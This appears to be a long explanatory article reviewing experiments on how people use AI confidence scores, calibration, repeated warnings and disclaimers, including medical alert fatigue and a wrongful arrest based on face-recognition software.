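*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to reinterpret inaccurate confidence scores. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour was most numerous, along with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

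Participants were in four groups, each with a different relationship between the AI's confidence score and its accuracy. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. The overconfident AI was usually right only when its score was above 75%, while the underconfident AI was usually right when its score was above 25%. In the last group, the scale was reversed, so a low score meant that the AI was probably right.

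| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those in the standard group. This is strong evidence that a miscalibrated score need not mislead people for long if its errors follow a simple pattern.

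To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers modelled how a person converts the displayed confidence, c, into a perceived chance that the AI is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A person with those values would read "85%" as 86% but "20%" as 41%, so they would trust the AI too much when its score was low.

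After each trial, the model compares v with the result, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. Suppose someone thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right, but it is wrong. The error is −0.8, so with a learning rate of 0.1, b falls by 0.08. Many such corrections can add up to a large change. If b fell to −1.1 while w stayed at 1, the person would read "90%" as 75% and "75%" as 50%.

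The reversed scale was harder because w had to become negative. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, defined as getting at most 60% of the last 20 trials right. Their average w ended close to zero, which means they had largely stopped responding to the score.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's bias stayed the same throughout, participants got feedback on every trial, and the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly. The token probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study were much less informative.

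Doctors and chatbot users rarely get feedback like that. A doctor who sends home a patient with a bleed may find out only if he comes back to the same hospital. Chatbot users could often check an answer themselves, but many do not. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a linked source for only about a third of the AI's answers, even though they were paid to answer medical questions. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it.

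Even regular feedback takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose the doctor learns the outcome of 20 scans marked "85% confident". If the score is accurate, about 17 readings should be right. But software that was right only 70% of the time would still get at least 17 right in about 11% of such batches, and those batches would give the doctor no reason for suspicion.

Feedback can also fail to correct a misunderstanding of what a percentage refers to. New Yorkers had heard percentages in forecasts since 1965 and could see whether it rained, yet about a third of those Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed chose the wrong meaning. Across all five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to understand them (a correlation of 0.2). Experience may even seem to confirm the mistaken belief that "30%" means rain for 30% of the time, because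 a shower that lasts a few hours fits that belief.

With general-purpose chatbots, what a user learns about stated confidence on one task may not apply to another. Erlei and Gadiraju point out that people now use a single system for tasks on which its reliability differs, such as checking grammar and planning a trip. Even within one task, a user who learns to discount the system's confidence on hard questions could be misled on easy ones, where models tend to be underconfident.

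## Whether showing confidence improves decisions

A doctor who fully understands a confidence score may still not make better decisions with it. The score helps her decide which outputs to doubt, but doubting an output improves her decision only if she can do better herself.

### The break-even point

System B from the earlier example is right on 57 of the 60 cases it marks "95%" and on 13 of the 40 it marks "32.5%", so a user who always follows it is right 70 times. If she follows it only on the 60 high-confidence cases, and her own judgment is right on 60% of the 40 low-confidence cases, she gets 24 of those right and 81 overall. If she is right on only 30% of them, she gets 12 right and 69 overall, one fewer than if she had always followed the system. She breaks even at 32.5%, the system's own accuracy on those cases.

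More generally, if she overrides n outputs that have a chance a of being right, and her own answers have a chance h of being right, the number of right answers changes on average by

n × (h − a)

In the first case this is 40 × (0.60 − 0.325) = 11. Calibration matters because the displayed score is her only guide to a. If the outputs marked "32.5%" were actually right 65% of the time, overriding them would lose her two right answers instead of gaining her 11.

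A score as low as 32.5% makes sense only when a question has more than two possible answers. If an AI checking scans for bleeding gave "no bleed" a 32.5% chance, it would be giving "bleed" 67.5% and should display that instead. With only two possible answers, a calibrated score for the preferred answer never falls below 50%, so overriding the AI on the most uncertain scans helps only if the doctor is right about them more than half the time.

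Her overall accuracy is a poor guide to h, because the scans that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. A doctor who reads 90% of all scans correctly might manage only 55% of those marked "60% confident", and she would do better to follow the software on those. Few people know their accuracy on such a narrow set of cases, and working with AI may make it harder to judge. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help, and confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked unaided. Li and colleagues found that when people predicted incomes, their self-confidence tended to drift towards the AI's, which adds to the problem.

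The formula also counts every error equally. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while an unnecessary second scan wastes some time and money. The doctor may therefore have good reason to order another scan after an "85% confident" reading, even if the software reads scans better than she does.

### When the score is wrong

People respond to confidence scores whether or not the scores are reliable. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. People in an earlier pilot solved about 26% without help.

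The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high on a right suggestion or low on a wrong one. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on seven others where the labels were reversed. Participants were much more likely to accept a right suggestion when its label was "high". With a "low" label, the odds of keeping a wrong answer were about six times the odds of switching to the right one, compared with about half with a "high" label.

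Fregosi and colleagues use the word "calibrated" in an unusual way. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense makes 15 errors in every 100 outputs it marks "85%", and their definition would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. No developer could remove them without knowing in advance which outputs were wrong, so a hospital could not expect a 20-point gain from buying better-calibrated software. The experiment is better evidence that people follow labels, even poor ones. Across the 15 puzzles marked high or low confidence, the label matched whether the answer was correct eight times, little more often than expected by chance.

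Everyone saw a label on every puzzle, so the experiment cannot show whether a label is better than none. The same puzzles had fitting labels for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied calibration in the usual sense, as a property of the whole system. They asked 126 people to decide whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos, participants judged 30 more, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They never learned which answers were right.

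| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Over-reliance rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Under-reliance rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI's displayed confidence was ten points too high, and rejected more correct advice when it was ten points too low. Either error removed roughly 40% of the benefit of consulting the AI. The AI was equally accurate in all three groups, which is good evidence that the confidence scores caused the difference.

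Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as people with the calibrated AI trusted theirs. A doctor in that position would not know that the AI's confidence figure understated the danger, which would help excuse her.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether warning users about the bias would help. Before the practice photos, they told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they gave them feedback on each practice photo and on overall performance. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions were not significantly better than in the first experiment. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment,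 and by 7.0 points with the underconfident AI, compared with 6.5.

The warning about overconfidence reduced over-reliance from 41.3% to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning's wording may partly explain this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have read "80%" as 60% and overcorrected.

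Participants also had only ten photos to learn how much to correct the scores, while the people who learned to correct a biased score in Li and Steyvers' experiment had 50 trials. A developer that knows its scores are ten points too high would do better to lower them than to tell users about the error.

### Showing a score and hiding it

To test whether confidence scores help, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared people who saw them with people who got the same advice without them. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), the study found that scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but were not enough on their own to improve joint decisions. Part of the explanation was that people need knowledge the AI lacks to make up for its errors. This is the break-even condition again, because knowing when to doubt the AI is of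 little use to someone who cannot improve on its answer.

In a later comparison, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) found that showing confidence could help or harm decisions. They asked 135 people to sort 192 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each person answered alone, saw advice from one of three AI systems and answered again. One system was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Half the participants saw only the system's top choice. The others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

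Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate system and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate one. It made no significant difference with the system whose accuracy was in between. Someone who would otherwise get 60% of answers right would get about 63% right with the most accurate system and about 54% with the least accurate.

The display also changed how often people took the AI's advice. Their odds of changing their first answer fell by 30% with the best system and rose by 56% with the worst. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused the increase, because the worst system also had the largest calibration error, but they could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The shaded display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so its effects may not come from confidence alone.

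*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from showing probabilities. In its first comparison, participants in groups of 20 each attempted ten visual puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. People without AI got 24.6% right, while accuracy in the four groups with AI ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%. The group that saw a probability for every option scored highest, but chance could explain the differences among these four groups. The comparison was also imperfect because the group that saw only answers got half of them from a different model.

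Their second comparison used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. The similar totals conceal two opposite effects:

| | Answer only | Answer and probabilities | Effect on total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right (6 of 10 questions) | 62.5% | 55.0% | −4.5 points |
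| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong (4 of 10 questions) | 27.5% | 35.0% | +3.0 points |

The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical in general without helping them choose when to be sceptical. Both groups would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time.

On the same questions, a written explanation from ChatGPT-5 raised accuracy to 72.5%. Unlike a percentage, an explanation gives readers an argument they can check for mistakes. But explanations can't replace scores on every task. On the visual puzzles, people who read explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group.

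The probabilities shown with the visual puzzles contained useful information. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top choice was far enough ahead of its second, and the participant's answer otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They worked it out after the experiment, so the result may overstate its benefit, but it used the participants' own answers and the same probabilities they had seen. The gap suggests that participants were poor at deciding when to accept the AI's answer.

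### When the AI is sure

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), MIT economist Agarwal and two colleagues, Moehring and Wolitzky, measured in more detail where people go wrong. They asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, told participants so and checked that they understood. Participants could search the internet, earned a bonus for each right answer and saw the correct answer after each statement.

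The researchers then estimated V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an estimate of x. Someone who simply copies the AI is right with a probability of

max(x, 1 − x)

An AI estimate of 80% means "probably true" and an estimate of 20% means "probably false", and copying either answer is right 80% of the time. People improve on the AI wherever V(x) is higher than the accuracy they would get by copying it.

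When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than if they had copied it. But when the estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better to copy it, so the break-even point was a little under 70% confidence. Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied every estimate, because their gains on the uncertain statements almost exactly offset their losses on the others.

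The losses came largely from people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how participants combined the AI's estimate with their own information, and found that people gave the estimate about the right weight but gave their own information too much. In an earlier study of medical diagnosis, a team also led by Agarwal had blamed too little faith in the AI. The two explanations call for different remedies, because evidence of the AI's accuracy may persuade a doctor who underrates it, but a doctor who overrates her own judgment needs to see her own mistakes.

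Participants also worked less when the AI reported high confidence, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This is sensible if the scores are accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the reduced effort did little harm to participants' accuracy. It would be more dangerous with inflated scores, because users would spend the least time checking the AI's most confident errors. Dell'Acqua (2022), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found a setting where more precise information from an AI reduced effort so much that people did better with a less precise version.

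In a second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. When the AI decided a statement itself, no person saw it.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three estimates: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
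| AI decides when it is sure, people decide the rest | Only the average for the statements left to them | 74.7% |
| AI decides when it is sure, people decide the rest | The AI's exact estimate | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people made every decision themselves. That gain reflects the AI's answers as well as its confidence, because hiding an estimate hid both. Showing three confidence levels worked as well as showing exact percentages, so a developer may lose little by simplifying its scores, provided that each level still comes with a number. Participants saw numbers such as "81%", so they did not have to interpret a phrase like "likely true".

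The AI's confidence scores were more useful for choosing whether the AI or a person should judge a statement than for helping people judge it. The best results came from letting the AI decide the statements it was sure about. Showing people its confidence in the remaining statements then added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

If the hospital let its software clear the scans it was most confident about, no doctor would see those scans or their scores. Responsibility for a scan cleared by mistake would have to stay with the developer or with the hospital that chose the threshold, because there would be no user to blame.

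Better models also leave users less to contribute. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate applies to checking facts that anyone can look up, whereas a doctor who can examine her patient has information that the software may never receive.

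### Adjusting the score to the reader

If people give accurate scores the wrong weight, a developer could try to compensate by changing what it displays. Nizri and colleagues tested a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make choices under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula for the weight they give to a probability p is

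w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A lower γ means greater distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which other researchers had estimated for Americans. At this value, people treat "90%" as if it were about 79% and "10%" as if it were about 17%. A developer would therefore have to display "90%" to make someone respond as they should to a 79% chance.

In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw the model's raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or calibrated probabilities with the prospect-theory correction, and two other groups served as checks.

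Calibration alone made almost no difference to people's choices, although it cut the rain model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. The correction brought choices significantly closer to the predictions in both experiments, but did not change how much people said they trusted the model.

A closer match between choices and predictions does not necessarily mean better decisions. Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly choices correlated with predictions, not whether people cancelled on wet days or lent to borrowers who repaid. Every group saw a probability, so the experiments do not show how people would have decided without one.

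Other evidence on exaggerated scores is mixed. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate. In Li and colleagues' photo experiment, overstating confidence by ten points made participants less accurate. Exaggeration can help people who stick to their own wrong answers, but it also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Agarwal and colleagues warn that any benefit may fade once users learn that the scores are not calibrated.

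An adjusted score would also mislead a doctor who took it literally, and the developer could hardly argue afterwards that the doctor had knowingly accepted the risk.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Li and colleagues compared accurate scores with inaccurate ones, so their 11.9-point gain reflects the benefit of an AI with accurate scores, not the benefit of adding scores to its advice. Agarwal and colleagues' 3.5 points also include the benefit of the advice itself. Measuring the value of disclosure requires comparing the same advice with and without the score, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues tried to do.

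In those studies, the possible benefit may be too small to detect. With system B, a user who is right on 60% of the unsure cases gains 11 correct answers in 100 by overriding the AI on them, but a user who is right on 35% gains only 1. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Each of Cohen and colleagues' groups gave only 200 answers, so a true improvement of a few points could easily have gone undetected. Their results are good evidence against a large benefit from showing probabilities on those tasks, but weak evidence against a small one.

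Scores also differ in how informative they are when the user needs them. If the doctor and the software agree, the score rarely changes her decision. It matters when they disagree, and a score that works well on average can fail in those cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 24 trivia matches between teams of experienced players and AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one team correctly chose nitrogen. One of its AI partners answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and the other answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

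Across the matches, when people and AI disagreed, the confidence scores were little better than chance at indicating who was right. The players still did better with AI than without it, and they rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7% of the time). They were more easily misled when an AI agreed with them. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to benefit from the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. Every team saw scores throughout, so the matches cannot show how the players would have done without them. The results do suggest that experienced people can benefit from an AI whose stated confidence is nearly useless.

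The explanations may have helped. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. With practice, their error rate on these questions also fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

None of the experiments that compared showing a score with hiding it involved professionals doing their own work, so it is uncertain whether a score would help or harm decisions in the hospital case. The people sorting blurred images saw the same image as the AI and had little to add, whereas a doctor can ask about the fall, test the patient's reflexes and compare an older scan. She therefore has more to gain from a score that helps her decide when to look further. But she also has other patients waiting, and she may consider "85% confident" high enough to skip those checks.

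## How people respond to warnings they see repeatedly

Most of the experiments on confidence scores asked people to make only a few dozen decisions, but a doctor may see messages from her software thousands of times a year, and many chatbots display the same warning about possible mistakes under every answer. People who ignore such a message may have stopped noticing it, or they may have learned, often correctly, that it contains no useful information.

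### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. According to a common theory, the brain forms a model of something the first time a person sees it and automatically compares what they see later with that model. A close match dampens the response, so a familiar warning gets less attention before the reader has decided anything about it.

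Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, then fell further. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people over five days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in a fixed design, and 20 others in four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

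Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes settled on some part of a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Within a day, each repetition of a fixed warning reduced the count by about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a varied one.

People might look less at a familiar warning but still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on the list. Students saw about five notices a day.

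At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose notices always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose notices kept changing appearance rejected 76%.

The apps were safe, so some students may have learned that ignoring the notice did them no harm. That could explain part of the decline in both groups, but it cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between them, because both had the same harmless experience. The gap is good evidence that familiarity itself made people less likely to obey the notice.

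These notices interrupted the students and required a response. Small print under a chat window does neither, so users may tune it out even faster, although the two experiments didn't test this. People who are used to a message could also miss a change in it. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed new content in a dialogue box they had seen repeatedly.

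Habituation bears on whether a user deserves blame for missing a warning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report of the five-day experiment by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, attributes habituation to an automatic brain response rather than wilful carelessness. That strengthens the comparison between a regular chatbot user and the forgetful babysitter. The user could still deserve some blame, because she could have made a habit of checking important answers whether or not she noticed the warning.

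### When dismissing an alert is reasonable

Hospital prescribing systems interrupt doctors with alerts about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, reports that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. But reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, depending on the study.

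A high override rate is weak evidence of inattention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, she knows of an exception, or she has good medical reasons.

People are often right to dismiss alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed all of them unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts overall was probably higher.

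*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug events in 2014. About 5.5 million of those dismissals were inappropriate, and these led to roughly 196,600 cases of harm. That is about one case for every 290 dismissals, so a clinician's own experience will nearly always suggest that dismissing an alert is safe.

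Justified dismissal can also turn into habit. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described reading an alert the first time, deciding it was irrelevant and relying on that judgment from then on, adding that "you just click through them automatically". The first dismissal may have been sound, but a clinician who keeps clicking through would miss any change in the patient or the drug.

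In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish habituation from overload. They analysed about 1.6 million alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. If clinicians were overloaded, they would be less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them and more repeats. If they were habituating, they would accept a new alert often at first and less often as the months passed.

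The records fit overload better than the idea that clinicians gradually get used to reminders and ignore them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

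Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and clinicians may already have been used to the new reminders' format. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their stronger finding concerns repeated reminders about the same patient, which clinicians have good reason to dismiss because they seldom contain anything new.

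### Why a constant warning carries no information

A standing disclaimer is the extreme case of a repeated alert. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong, and attaches a warning to every answer. The warning tells a user nothing about any particular answer, which still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead flags only 100 answers, 40 of which are wrong, a flagged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

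| | Answers | Wrong | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every answer | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Selective warning: flagged | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Selective warning: not flagged | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

Like system B's low confidence scores, the flags show a user with limited time which answers to check first.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one:

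odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | right)

P(warning | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that carry the warning, and P(warning | right) is the share of right answers that do. Both are 1 for the constant warning, so the odds of error stay at 50:950. The selective warning appears on 80% of wrong answers and about 6.3% of right ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 12.7, from 1:19 to 2:3, which is a 40% chance of error.

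Someone who doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes can learn it from a constant warning, but only once. She can't learn from "AI can make mistakes" whether the error rate is 5% or 50%. A developer could slow habituation by changing the notice's colour or shape, but although users would pay more attention to it, it still wouldn't help them choose which answers to check.

Selective flags, like confidence scores that vary from case to case, avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. In the example, 60 of the 100 flags are false alarms, and users who see enough of them may start to dismiss the flags. The ten unflagged errors also become harder to catch, because users have less reason to look for them.

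### Experiments with disclaimers

A standing disclaimer might still help by making people more careful about every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people. Each answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

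One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
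|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance. Highlighting and implied answers also seem to have reduced useful reliance, though the drops on these questions were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by the ratio.

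The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. When reliance is defined as adopting the AI's estimate almost completely, people who saw the disclaimer relied on bad advice less often (21% against 32%), but they also relied on good advice less often (39% against 47%). Only the difference for bad advice was statistically significant.

The benefit on the logic questions is also uncertain. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one or two results like this would be expected by chance. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

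General caution does more harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI were right in 90 of every 100 disagreements and people behaved as they did on the logic questions. People with plain advice would choose correctly about 64 times, and people with highlighting only about 53 times, because they would reject more good advice. People with the disclaimer would choose correctly about 70 times, but only if its apparent benefit is real.

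Each person answered four questions and so saw the disclaimer at most four times. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a new warning and cannot show habituation. Bo and colleagues caution that the effect may not last.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording that ChatGPT users see. The study gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the answer came with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time when it did not.

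The title overstates the evidence. Students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are consistent with a warning halving the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubling them. Because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, the experiment cannot show whether the warning improved anyone's judgment.

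*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a company's customer-service assistant. It similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, because they direct attention to particular answers. The review includes the experiments by Bo and colleagues and Kıyak and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings. Few of the studies examined real use, and most measured whether people relied on an answer but not whether they had doubted or checked it.

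Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of placement on how much people said a disclaimer influenced them, but the study had only 52 respondents.

### What users say they do

Most people already know what a standing disclaimer tells them, that AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

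Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking AI output, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. The rest said they checked rarely or never. Respondents may check less often than they said, because participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not open the sources for most of the AI's answers.

Eleven percent of respondents said they checked answers that looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this approach would miss the most dangerous errors, which are plausible mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Others said that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. One had checked at first but had "become more trusting of its responses" with use. A standing disclaimer does nothing to counter this growing trust, because it looks the same however many good answers come before it.

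Kelley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of sample notices they liked or found helpful and the parts they did not. In one notice, "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5. Respondents reacted worse to some longer explanations of AI errors. The researchers advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain how to check an answer. Several of them work for Google, which has a commercial interest in notices that users like. The survey did not test whether popular wording leads users to check more.

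### Warnings on particular answers

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tried a more selective approach in everyday use. They built a browser extension that sends each chatbot answer to a second AI model, which checks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. If it finds one, a small coloured label appears under the answer, and the user can click it to see the reason. Forty-five frequent chatbot users installed the extension for two weeks, with the labels hidden for the first week.

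Of 45 people, 44 said that the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of flagged answers when the labels were visible and 8.7% when they were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures would not include any checks people made elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

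The labels may have reassured people about unlabelled answers. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". On a five-point scale, participants' ratings of how often they sought alternative viewpoints fell from 3.64 in the first week to 2.93 in the second. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether the labels caused the fall.

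The extension flagged 43.9% of answers in the second week, far more than the 10% in the earlier example. Many flags concerned the chatbot's manner rather than its accuracy, so a flag was only a rough guide to whether an answer was wrong. One week of visible labels was also too short to show whether people would keep reading them.

### "An investigative lead only"

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft of watches that he had not committed, after face-recognition software matched a blurry security-camera image to his driving-licence photo. The Michigan State Police report on the match stated in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and was not probable cause, the legal grounds needed for an arrest.

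This notice was clearer than "AI can make mistakes" because it told detectives that they needed more evidence. They looked for some by showing a security contractor six photos, including Williams's, and she picked him out. But she had seen only the camera footage, not the theft. Face-recognition software selects people who resemble the image, so someone comparing the same image with the same face can easily repeat its mistake. Williams, who had no chance to read the notice before his arrest, spent about 30 hours in custody.

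There have been other cases like his. In 2025, The Washington Post examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of face recognition. It reported that 15 of them had arrested people identified by the software without having independent evidence that linked those people to the crime. In most cases, this violated the department's own policy.

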